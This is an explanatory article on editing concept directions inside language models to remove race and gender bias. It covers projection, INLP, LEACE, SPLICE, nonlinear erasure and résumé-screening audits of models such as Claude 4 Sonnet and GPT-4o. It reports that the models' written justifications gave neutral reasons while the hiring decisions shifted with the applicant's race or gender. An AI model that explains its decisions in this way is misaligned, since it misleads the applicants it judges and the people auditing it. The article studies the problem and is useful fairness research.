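# Editing Internal Concepts to Make Language Models Fairer and More Robust

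## What does it mean to find a concept that a language model uses?

A language model is a neural network that calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Interpretability research studies the calculations inside these networks as well as their outputs. Researchers have found numerical patterns inside models that track human concepts, such as the gender or race of a person in the text, or the harmfulness of a request. Several groups now propose altering these patterns directly so that models treat people more equally, stop relying on misleading cues, or become harder to trick into giving dangerous help.

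In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet the same résumé twice and asked whether to interview the candidate for an IT job at Meta. The prompt warned against discrimination and mentioned more than 200 applicants for 20 interview slots. The two versions differed only in the applicant's name, pronouns and matching email address, with Tamika Williams (she/her) in one and Todd Baker (he/him) in the other. The model answered "Yes" for Williams and "No" for Baker. Its written reasoning listed the same long IT experience, engineering degree and military background both times, but treated the government work as transferable for Williams and as a drawback for Baker. Neither explanation mentioned race or gender, and Karvonen and Marks found no explanation that mentioned either when they checked 63 résumés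 on which the answer changed with the demographic signal.

Studies disagree about how often models do this and whom it favours. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points. The thirteen later models either showed no reliable gap or favoured Black-sounding names by up to 3.01 points. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage, and found no statistically significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons between groups after correcting for multiple testing. A candidate's place in the list affected the rankings about as much as any name did. The Williams and Baker pair therefore illustrates the bias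 that internal edits are meant to remove, but it is a poor guide to how common that bias is in current models.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a series of layers, each of which changes it. The list for a token at a given layer is called the token's activation at that layer. An activation has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

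Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. Attention heads move information from one token's activation to another's. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each token's activation separately. Neither part overwrites what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the arrangement as a "residual stream": each part takes the current activation as its input and adds its output to it. The activation at layer ℓ is then the starting list plus everything that the layers so far have added:

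h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention output + MLP output, summed over layers 1 to ℓ)

Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. In the résumé example, attention heads can carry information about the name "Tamika" from its tokens to the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Editing the activations somewhere along that route could, in principle, stop the name from affecting the answer.

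The additive structure suggests editing a direction in the space of possible activations. If a layer marks a person as female by adding roughly the same list of numbers every time, then gender corresponds to such a direction, and an activation's position along it measures how strongly the concept is present. A single entry in the list is usually a worse choice, because one artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) recounts early support for the idea of directions from word representations, where subtracting the representation of "women" from that of "men" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king".

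The general claim that concepts take this form is called the linear representation hypothesis, which *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes as "not one hypothesis but a family". One version, which *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) takes from earlier work by Park and colleagues, is that all pairs of inputs differing in one concept share a subspace. Another is only that a linear classifier can measure the concept. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that fits many concepts but not some well-documented representations. They also discuss the possibility that models store more concepts than an activation has entries. If so, the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, and an edit along one of them will slightly affect others.

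### Three ways to locate a concept

The simplest method is the difference in means. A researcher collects two sets of texts that differ in the concept, records the activations at some layer, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other. As an invented example with only three entries per activation, suppose texts about women average (2, 4, 1) and texts about men average (2, 1, 5). The difference is (0, 3, −4), which scaled to length one gives the concept direction (0, 0.6, −0.8). To find a text's position along this direction, the researcher multiplies its activation by the direction entry by entry and adds up the products. The average is 1.6 for texts about women and −3.4 for texts about men. A new text with activation (7, 3, 1) scores 1.0, close to the average for women, and its large first entry has no effect because the direction's first entry is zero. Karvonen and Marks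 found their race and gender directions this way, separately at every layer and with an extra rescaling step. The method's weakness is that the direction also includes anything else that differs between the two sets of texts. If the women in the sample are mostly nurses, the "gender" direction will partly be a nursing direction.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict the concept from activations. The usual linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the activation and training sets the weights w and the constant b, and then converts the result into a probability. The weights form a direction, which may differ from the difference in means because training finds whatever separates the two sets best, even if that is a minor by-product of the concept. A probe's accuracy can also reflect the power of the probe more than the content of the activation. To check for this, Barez and colleagues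 recommend training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and seeing whether it does nearly as well.

Both methods require someone to name the concept in advance and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without the labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

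x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here x is the activation, each v is a fixed direction, each f is the amount of that direction in this activation, b is a constant, and ε is the error, the part of x that the dictionary doesn't capture. The dictionary entries are called latents. Training penalises both the error and the total size of the f values, so that most f values are zero for any one token. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, and ε still accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance.

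A researcher then reads the passages on which a latent is strongest and gives it a label, such as "female pronouns". This can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, which is useful when the unwanted cue is unknown. But the dictionaries are not very stable. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their latents. A latent can also fail to activate on text that fits its label. In their example, a latent for words that start with S does not activate on "short" because a more specific latent for "short" activates instead. Barez and colleagues consider probes and other supervised methods more direct when the concept is already known.

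### Readable and used

None of these methods shows that the model's output depends on the concept. A probe could probably learn to read the length of an applicant's surname from the model's activations on a résumé, but that wouldn't mean surname length affects who gets an interview. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the concept. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, one has to change the feature and see whether the output changes. If it does, the feature is a causal feature.

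The systematic version of the test is causal mediation analysis, which comes from medical statistics. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, and causal mediation analysis separates the two. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to language models, treating the model's input as the drug and an internal component as the aspirin.

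In their worked example, the prompt "The nurse said that" gives "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. To get the indirect effect of one component, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set that component to the value it would have had with "man", then measured how far the ratio moved. For the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the component at its "nurse" value. The causal question is much cleaner here than in medicine, because researchers can easily run the same model with and without a change, while a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment.

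Vig and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In the small version, changing only 10 of the 144 attention heads matched the effect of changing all of them on sentences that test which person a pronoun refers to. The total effects were tiny in a copy with random weights, so the association came from training. The concentration in a few components was encouraging for anyone who hopes to edit out a bias, although GPT-2 is very small by present standards.

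Later work asks the same question about SAE latents, usually without a second prompt to borrow values from. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, define the indirect effect of a feature f on an output y as

IE = log p(y | f) − log p(y | do(f = 0))

The "do" means that the researcher sets the feature to zero while the model runs, which is called ablation. If the model gives the label "female" a probability of 0.60 with the latent in place and 0.30 without it, the indirect effect is log 2, or about 0.69, and the latent was raising the probability of that answer. (Marks and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their sign is reversed.) Zero is a sensible baseline for a latent because it means that this dictionary entry is absent, whereas it has no such meaning for an arbitrary component of the raw activation.

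Measuring this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every latent, which is too slow for a large dictionary. A faster method uses gradients. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives a slope for every latent at once. The slope is the rate at which the log-probability of the output changes as the latent changes. Multiplying it by the latent's current value estimates how much the log-probability would drop if the latent were set to zero. For example, a latent with value 2 and slope 0.3 gets an estimate of 0.6.

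The estimate assumes that the log-probability changes in a straight line as the latent goes from its current value to zero. If the log-probability instead rises steeply as the latent increases from zero and then levels off, the slope at the current value is close to zero and the latent looks unimportant when it is not. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the two values. Marks and colleagues used ten points and found that this made estimates much more accurate in the earliest parts of the network, where using a single slope had underestimated effects. Both methods give approximations that are good for picking candidates out of thousands, but the candidates still need to be tested with an actual ablation.

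### What counts as robust or fair

*Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness as reliable performance under varying conditions, including deliberate attacks and differences between the training data and the data a system encounters in use. The two kinds of robustness that matter for internal edits are resistance to attacks, especially jailbreaks, and independence from spurious cues. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse. A spurious cue is a property of the input that predicts the right label in the training data but should not decide the answer. For example, if every nurse in a set of training biographies is a woman and every professor is a man, a classifier can tell the two professions apart perfectly using gender alone, but it will then mislabel male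 nurses.

Fairness has several conflicting definitions. Counterfactual fairness, in the loose sense that most résumé tests use, requires that the decision stay the same when only a demographic attribute changes. For example, a résumé should get the same decision whether the name on it is Todd Baker or Tamika Williams. The strict version requires much more than a name swap can test, because the decision must stay the same even if the person's race had been different from the start, along with whatever would have followed from that, such as where they went to school. Demographic parity requires that each group receive favourable decisions at the same rate.

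Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and a model selects exactly those who hold a certain certificate, which 60 people in A and 30 in B have. The model passes the swap test because no one's result depends on their group, but it selects 60 percent of A and 30 percent of B. To select 45 percent of each group while still preferring certificate holders, it would have to reject 15 holders from A and accept 15 people from B who lack the certificate. A certificate holder would then have a 75 percent chance of selection in group A and a 100 percent chance in group B, which fails the swap test. The model could satisfy both parity and the swap test only by giving the certificate no weight.

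Which definition is right depends partly on why the certificates are unequally distributed. Binkyte and colleagues contrast a view that accepts differences in observed merit with one that seeks to correct historical inequality, and no measurement inside a model can settle which view is right. Removing a gender direction from the activations is meant to help the model pass the swap test, but it does not guarantee parity among real applicants, whose résumés differ.

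Résumé audits blur the distinction because they send identical qualifications under both sets of names, so any gap between the groups must come from the names. But a small gap can hide many individual differences. In Gao and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs, favoring the White-sounding name in 953 and the Black-sounding name in 443. The 2.12-point gap reflects only the difference between those two counts. Every later model, including those with no significant gap, also gave different answers in at least 547 pairs. Some of these differences may have little to do with race, since any change of name might change the answer in a borderline case. But they show that a model can have an average gap of zero and still treat individual applicants unequally.

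### Why an edit might carry over, and why it might not

An instruction not to discriminate has to work in every prompt an employer might write, each with its own job description, company culture and selection rules. Karvonen and Marks doubt that wording alone can ensure this. They expect more from an internal edit because a model seems to represent gender in much the same way whether the text concerns a nurse, a loan or an engineering job. If one direction represents gender in all these prompts, a researcher can find it on simple examples and remove its influence everywhere, including in situations nobody tested. This is plausible but does not always work. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, who cut racial bias by about half in two small models but found that the edit transferred poorly between prompt templates.

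The same information can also reach the output by more than one path. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that controls refusal may not be the only way a model represents refusal, and the same goes for gender. Other components can also compensate for one that a researcher has disabled, which is called the hydra effect, so behaviour that stays the same after an ablation does not prove that the model never used the feature. In the résumé case, the words "Tamika" and "she/her" are still in the prompt after the edit, so a later attention head can copy the information again, perhaps in a form that does not lie along the edited direction.

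## How is a concept removed from a model's activations?

The simplest edit finds the concept's direction and sets every activation's position along it to zero. If v is an activation and u is the concept direction scaled to length one, the edited activation is

v′ = v − (v·u)u

The dot product v·u is the position of the activation v along the direction u. Subtracting (v·u)u from v sets that position to zero and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. This operation is an orthogonal projection.

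Suppose activations have only two entries, and their average is (3, 1) for texts about women and (1, 1) for texts about men. The difference is (2, 0), so u = (1, 0). A text with activation (2.8, 0.5) has position 2.8 along u, and projection turns it into (0, 0.5). Projection also turns both averages into (0, 1).

### Repeating the projection

The example takes the direction u from the difference in means because taking it from a probe's weights is less reliable. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) found in *Null It Out* that after they projected out one probe's weights, a newly trained probe could often still predict the concept.

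This happens because a probe's weights may not point along the difference between the groups. Suppose the first entry tends to rise by half a unit for each unit increase in the second, for reasons unrelated to gender. A probe can then predict gender better by subtracting half the second entry from the first, which cancels noise in the first, so its weights will point along (2, −1). Projecting out that direction leaves a difference of (0.4, 0.8) between the averages for women and men, which a second probe can use to predict gender.

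Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore repeats the procedure, each time training a new probe on the projected activations and projecting out its weights, until new probes do no better than chance. The complete edit is the product of all the projections. Each round deletes one dimension, along with anything else the model stored there. In the two-entry example, a second round would set both entries to zero.

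In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) measured this side effect on Bias in Bios, a dataset of about 400,000 short online biographies, each labeled with a gender and one of 28 professions. They ran the biographies through BERT, an early Google language model, and compressed its summary activation for each text to 300 entries. A probe could predict gender from these activations with 99.3 percent accuracy, compared with 53.5 percent for always guessing the more common gender. One round of INLP lowered the probe's accuracy only to 99.0 percent. A hundred rounds lowered it to 53.2 percent, but also lowered a profession classifier's accuracy from 79.1 to 71.9 percent.

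Much of this damage is avoidable. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared 35 rounds of INLP with a single projection along the difference in means. On word representations, the single projection hid the concept from linear classifiers about as well as INLP did, and it changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. However, INLP scored better on a test of stereotyped word associations.

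### Choosing a neutral value

Projection puts every activation at zero along the concept direction, but zero may not be neutral. In the example, women average 3 and men average 1, so a position of zero is unusual for either group. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that this is common, because typical activations are often far from zero and the usual level of a concept is rarely "none". Their alternative, affine concept editing, moves each activation to the position of a chosen reference point v₀:

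v′ = v − (v·u)u + (v₀·u)u

A further term, αr, where r is the full difference in means, can then add a chosen amount of the concept. For a behaviour that a model either shows or doesn't, v₀ is the average activation when the behaviour is absent. Setting α to 0 then gives the average level without the behaviour, and setting it to 1 gives the average level with it.

Gender has no group in which it is absent in this sense. Karvonen and Marks therefore use the midpoint between the two groups, which is the same as setting α to one half:

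v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here b is the average of the two groups' positions along u. In the example b = 2, so (2.8, 0.5) becomes (2, 0.5), and the averages for women and men both become (2, 1). The researchers chose this edit after finding that setting positions along the race and gender directions to zero left some models, such as Google's Gemma-3, unable to give valid answers.

Projection and affine editing remove exactly the same information, because each method gives every text a single position along u. The value of that position can differ between the methods. A classifier trained on the edited activations can adjust its constant term to suit either value, but the language model's later layers have fixed weights, so the value affects how well they work.

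Both edits also remove information about other concepts where it overlaps with gender. Suppose a later layer scores an applicant's suitability for a job along (0.6, 0.8). The original activation scores 0.6 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.08. After the affine edit it scores 1.6, and after projection only 0.4. The affine edit raises the score of a second applicant, with activation (1.2, 0.5), from 1.12 to 1.6, so both applicants now score the same. This corrects the original gap of 0.96 if the gap was bias. But if the first entry also measured something relevant, such as experience in a profession that employs mostly women, the edit has removed that information too.

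### A game between eraser and classifier

INLP finds the best direction for predicting gender and deletes it, which is not the same as finding the deletion that does most to prevent prediction. R-LACE, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, searches for that deletion directly. They set it up as a game:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ)

Each xₙ is an activation and each yₙ is its gender label. θ is the weights of a linear classifier, and P is a projection that may delete only a fixed number of dimensions. Training alternates between adjusting θ to reduce the prediction error and adjusting P to increase it.

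A blend of two projections is usually not a projection, so the search is hard for methods that move in small steps. R-LACE allows blends during the search and in practice ends close to a true projection.

R-LACE removed one direction from BERT's activations on the Bias in Bios dataset, which cut a linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.3 to 52.5 percent. Accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.1 to 78.9 percent. The effect was weaker on fairness, which is usually measured on this dataset by the true-positive gap. This is the difference, within each profession, between the share of women and the share of men whom the classifier identifies correctly, combined across professions as a root mean square. R-LACE reduced the gap from 0.145 to 0.109, and 100 rounds of INLP reduced it to 0.099, so most of the gap remained even though gender was almost unreadable to a linear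 probe.

The same experiments included a more common approach, which trains the whole model so that a gender classifier attached to it fails. These classifiers fell to near chance during training, but new ones recovered gender with more than 99 percent accuracy. One classifier's failure doesn't show that others will fail, which is a good reason to want a proof.

### Why equal averages defeat linear classifiers

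Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can detect a concept from a model's activations if and only if all groups defined by the concept have the same average activation.

The short half of the proof assumes that women and men have the same average activation. A linear classifier gives each text a score, w·v + b, so its average score for a group equals the score of the group's average activation, and both groups have the same average score. The losses normally used to train such classifiers are convex, which means that the average loss over several scores is never lower than the loss at the average score. Giving everybody their shared average score therefore does at least as well, so no choice of w can beat setting w to zero.

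Nonlinear classifiers can use more than averages. Suppose that after an edit the women's activations are split evenly between −1 and 1, while all the men's are at 0. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression learns nothing from them. But a classifier that squares the activation gets 1 for every woman and 0 for every man, and separates them perfectly. (The proof is about losses, not the number of correct answers. With equally large groups, labelling everything above 0.5 as a woman would be right three times out of four, though ordinary training would not find that rule.)

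A single projection or affine edit along the difference in means also makes the averages equal, so it has the same guarantee at the edited layer. In their hiring experiments, Karvonen and Marks rescale the direction, which makes the guarantee only approximate.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit that achieves this with the smallest average squared change to the activations. Its formula is

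v′ = v − W⁺PW(v − m)

where m is the average of all activations. The matrix W "whitens" the data, meaning that it rescales and mixes the entries so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. P picks out the part of the whitened activation that varies with the concept, W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result. Everything comes from averages and covariances, so there is no training loop.

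When a concept has two groups, an affine edit sets the value along the concept direction to the same number for every text, whereas LEACE sets it to the value a linear formula predicts from the rest of the activation. In the running example, the second entry of (2.8, 0.5) is 0.5 below its average. An increase of one unit in the second entry goes with an increase of half a unit in the first, so LEACE sets the first entry to 2 − 0.25 = 1.75, assuming equally many texts about women and men. The two groups' averages stay equal because the second entry has the same average in both. This text moves further than it would under the affine edit, but the average squared change across all texts is smaller.

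On Bias in Bios, LEACE reduced profession accuracy from 79.3 to 77.3 percent and the true-positive gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the edited activations, accuracy rose to 78.1 percent but the gap widened to 0.158. One likely reason is that LEACE equalises the average activations of women and men overall without making them equal within each profession, where the gap is measured.

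The small size of the edit matters most when researchers apply it throughout a model. An edit at one layer changes the activations at every later layer, so edits calculated separately from the original model may not fit together. Belrose and colleagues' procedure, concept scrubbing, calculates LEACE for the first layer, applies it, runs the edited activations through to the next layer, and repeats. They used it to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from Meta's LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text but stayed at 0.69 when they deleted the same number of random dimensions, so the model evidently depended on the part-of-speech information. Another linear method, which ignores correlations between the activations' entries, raised the loss to 3.24, so much of its apparent effect was damage unrelated to parts of speech.

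LEACE needs a concept label for every activation it uses in its calculation. This is easy when BERT produces one summary activation per biography. Karvonen and Marks point out that labels for individual tokens often don't exist for models that generate text, which helps explain why they use the simpler affine edit.

### Preserving what the task needs

LEACE keeps the change to the activations small, but it can still remove information that a task depends on. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE to prevent this. Like LEACE, SPLICE makes the covariance between the activations and the concept zero, but it also leaves the covariance between the activations and the task label unchanged. Among the edits that meet both conditions, it chooses the one that changes the activations least.

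Suppose the suitable and unsuitable applicants in the running example differ on average by (0.6, 0.8). Projection shrinks this difference to (0, 0.8), and LEACE changes it to (0.4, 0.8). SPLICE keeps it at (0.6, 0.8) because it sets the first entry's distance from its average to 0.75 times the second entry's. No edit of this kind can meet both requirements if the concept and the task vary along the same direction.

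The restored first entry contains no new information, because SPLICE calculates it from the second. A newly trained classifier could get the same effect by giving the second entry more weight. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that refitting a linear classifier without a penalty on large weights leads to identical predictions after LEACE, SPLICE or any other projection that deletes the same directions. SPLICE can help only when the refitting includes such a penalty or when nothing is refit, as in a language model with fixed weights.

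They tested the first case on a version of Bias in Bios with two labels, whether the person is a professor and whether the person is male. They made the labels increasingly correlated in the training data but kept them uncorrelated in the test data. As the training correlation grew, SPLICE increasingly outperformed LEACE in both overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of gender and profession that the classifier handles worst.

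For the second case, they edited the last layer of Llama models and measured what influenced the choice between "he" and "she". In the original Llama 3 8B, a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.98, and a one-unit rise in its factual score, which separates "waiter" from "waitress", multiplied them by 19.02. LEACE reduced these factors to 0.88 and 7.68, and SPLICE reduced them to 0.82 and 13.43, so SPLICE removed the stereotype effect about as thoroughly and kept more of the factual one. But in Llama 2 7B, SPLICE raised the factual factor from 15.71 to 24.27, so preserving a covariance does not guarantee that behaviour stays the same. SPLICE also sometimes fails in middle layers, and there is no theory yet of when it should outperform LEACE.

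### Nonlinear erasure

None of these methods prevents a nonlinear classifier from recovering the concept. After R-LACE had removed gender from a set of word representations, small neural networks could still recover it with more than 90 percent accuracy. A language model's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may be able to recover a removed concept.

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt that protected against one family of nonlinear classifiers at a time. They found that the protection did not transfer to other families. A neural network with a single hidden layer recovered gender with 97 percent accuracy, whichever family they had protected against.

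More recent methods compare the groups' whole distributions of activations. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents LEOPARD, which searches for a projection that gives the activations of women and men the same distribution. To measure the difference, LEOPARD adds the average similarity between pairs of women to the average similarity between pairs of men, then subtracts twice the average similarity between women and men. With a suitable measure of similarity, the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The best version applies a form of LEACE first, because the search alone tends to leave some of the difference in averages.

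When LEOPARD kept 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions on the Bias in Bios dataset, the accuracy of nonlinear gender probes fell from 99.4 to 54.1 percent, very close to chance. Profession accuracy fell too, from 80.0 to 54.1 percent. With 150 dimensions kept, gender accuracy was 55.9 percent and profession accuracy was 65.5 percent. LEOPARD loses much more profession accuracy than linear erasure does, partly because it can only delete whole dimensions.

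Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, replace the projection with a series of small neural networks. Each network reduces a measure of dependence called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, which they estimate as

HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

K lists the similarity between each pair of activations, L lists the similarity between each pair of gender labels, H subtracts the averages, and n is the number of texts. The value is high when texts with similar activations tend to share a gender. In principle, it reaches zero only when activations and gender are independent. The networks also keep dependence high on the original activations and, where available, on profession labels.

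Obliviator brought the accuracy of gender probes close to chance on Bias in Bios. The best earlier methods left it 8 points above chance with ordinary BERT and 14 points above chance with a version trained to predict professions. The loss in profession accuracy depended on the model. It was mild when Obliviator had access to the profession labels and fully erased gender from the activations of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model.

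In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), proposed a different way to preserve information. An encoder e compresses each activation x into a new representation, and a decoder d reconstructs x from that representation together with the gender label c. Training minimises

average of ‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(x), c)

The decoder receives the gender label separately, so the encoder can leave gender out without making the reconstruction worse. Everything else has to go through the encoder. The constant λ sets how strongly training penalises any remaining dependence on gender.

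Perfect reconstruction together with complete independence is provably enough for perfect erasure: no classifier can recover the concept, and no other concept-free representation keeps more of the original activation. The proof assumes that each activation combines the concept with a remainder that is independent of it. This is rarely true of gender and profession, and training on a finite dataset won't achieve perfect reconstruction or complete independence. The results are still much better than earlier ones. When gender could be predicted from BERT activations with about 56 percent accuracy, the method kept profession accuracy at about 74 percent, compared with about 56 percent for Obliviator without profession labels and 61 percent with them. With DeepSeek activations, it kept 76 percent with similar gender leakage, compared with 50 to 70 percent.

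Some loss is unavoidable when a concept and a task are correlated. If every nurse were a woman and every surgeon a man, a classifier could not distinguish nurses from surgeons using activations with no information about gender. But the improvement from 61 to 74 percent on the same data suggests that much of the earlier loss came from the methods.

It is less clear whether complete nonlinear erasure is possible in practice. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, nobody can protect against every nonlinear classifier while leaving the rest of the activation intact. They suggest that, in the worst case, an activation could store the concept in a form like encryption, which no practical method could find and remove. The proof by Simai and colleagues is consistent with this, because it describes what a perfect solution would achieve, not whether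 training will find one. Near-chance results show only that the probes they tried failed, and stronger probes may still recover an erased concept.

Obliviator and the encoder produce new representations, which suit a newly trained classifier but not the next layer of an existing language model. The decoder partly solves this problem by converting a representation back into an activation with a chosen value of the concept. When Simai and colleagues used this to make Qwen2.5-7B's text less toxic, they added only the difference between the decoder's toxic and non-toxic versions to the original activation, because reconstruction errors would build up if they replaced the whole activation at every token.

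### Zeroing latents and changing weights

Setting a sparse autoencoder latent to zero is a narrower edit. If latent i has direction vᵢ and value fᵢ on a given token, the edited activation is

x′ = x − fᵢvᵢ

Where the latent is inactive, fᵢ is zero and nothing changes, whereas projection changes every activation with a nonzero component along u. The narrower edit leaves unrelated text alone, but it does not guarantee erasure, because the concept can remain in other latents or in the part of the activation that the dictionary does not capture. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of how specific latents can be. After the researchers ablated a group of latents for a word's first letter, the model still had a signal from which to extract the other letters. They suggest that a more general representation of spelling might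 exist elsewhere in the model.

All of these edits can operate while the model runs, and an operator can switch them off. Projection can also become permanent. Each attention or MLP part of a layer multiplies its internal result by a weight matrix W before adding it to the residual stream. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) shows that removing a direction r, scaled to length one, from that output is equivalent to replacing the matrix with

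W′ = W − rrᵀW

The new matrix is the same size as the old one, so the model needs no extra memory or time. If researchers change every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the one that produces the starting list for each token, no layer can write along r. The change affects every prompt, including those where the concept is relevant, such as a medical question that depends on the patient's sex. It also uses one fixed direction for the whole model, although the concept may lie along different directions at different layers.

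| Method | What it needs | What it changes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | A concept direction | Sets the position along the direction to zero | Linear erasure at that layer if the direction is the difference in means |
| INLP | Concept labels and a new probe each round | Deletes one direction per round, often dozens | Nothing until new linear probes fall to chance |
| Affine concept editing | A concept direction and a neutral value | Sets the position along the direction to the neutral value | The same as projection |
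| R-LACE | Concept labels and alternating training | Deletes a chosen number of directions, often one | No proof for classification, but linear probes near chance in tests |
| LEACE | Concept labels, averages and covariances | Makes the smallest average change that equalises group means | No linear classifier beats a constant guess under convex losses |
| SPLICE | The same, plus task labels | Deletes the same directions as LEACE but keeps the task covariance | The same as LEACE, plus an unchanged covariance with the task |
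| LEOPARD | Concept labels and a number of dimensions to keep | Deletes most dimensions | No proof, but nonlinear probes near chance in tests |
| Obliviator | Concept labels, with task labels optional | Replaces the activation with a new representation | Independence if HSIC reaches zero, which training only approaches |
| Encoder and decoder (October 2026) | Concept labels | Replaces the activation with a new representation | Complete erasure, but only with perfect reconstruction and independence |
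| Zeroing SAE latents | A trained autoencoder and a choice of latents | Subtracts those latents where they are active | None |
| Weight change | A concept direction | Alters the weights permanently | No layer writes along that direction, though the concept may lie along others |

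## Does removing race and gender make hiring decisions fairer?

Karvonen and Marks tested affine concept editing on four open-weight language models that were screening real résumés. They took 120 résumés from an information technology category, excluded nine very long ones, and gave the rest names and pronouns that suggested the applicant was Black or White and male or female. The qualifications on each résumé stayed the same under every name. Each model answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the applicant should get an interview.

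Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. One from an earlier study by Tamkin and colleagues forbade both favouring and disfavouring historically disadvantaged groups, and warned of legal consequences. Another told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the longest explained why fair screening means judging only skills, experience and potential.

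### Anti-bias prompts in realistic settings

Earlier studies found that instructions like these remove most bias, and Karvonen and Marks found much the same in a simple setting. Averaged over the four instructions, the race gap was at most 2 percentage points in each of the seven models they tested this way, though GPT-4o still favoured women by 3.8 points.

They then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, Mistral Small 24B accepted Black candidates 11.6 points more often than White candidates, up from 2.0 points. The gap was 8.9 points for Claude 4 Sonnet, 8.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.6 for GPT-4o. Women also had an advantage over men, usually a smaller one. These are averages, and a single instruction could produce a race gap of almost 15 points.

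Meta's stated wish for "as many different voices as we can get", quoted from its careers page, doesn't seem to explain the gaps. They stayed about the same size after Karvonen and Marks deleted everything related to diversity, and details from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction. The preference may come from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) compares models before and after this training, with 70,800 pairwise hiring decisions per model. The estimated effect of being female rose from 0.026 to 0.119. This would not explain why a company's name and culture bring out the preference.

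No wording of the instruction worked reliably. Mistral's race gap was 4.1 points with the instruction that forbade favouritism in both directions, and 13 to 15 points with the other three. The same instruction left Gemini with a gap of 10.8 points, nearly its largest. Gemini's gap also changed with the answer format. It almost disappeared when the prompt required a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, but returned to about 7 points when the prompt also told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10 percent.

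As with Williams and Baker, the written justifications showed no sign of bias. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in them.

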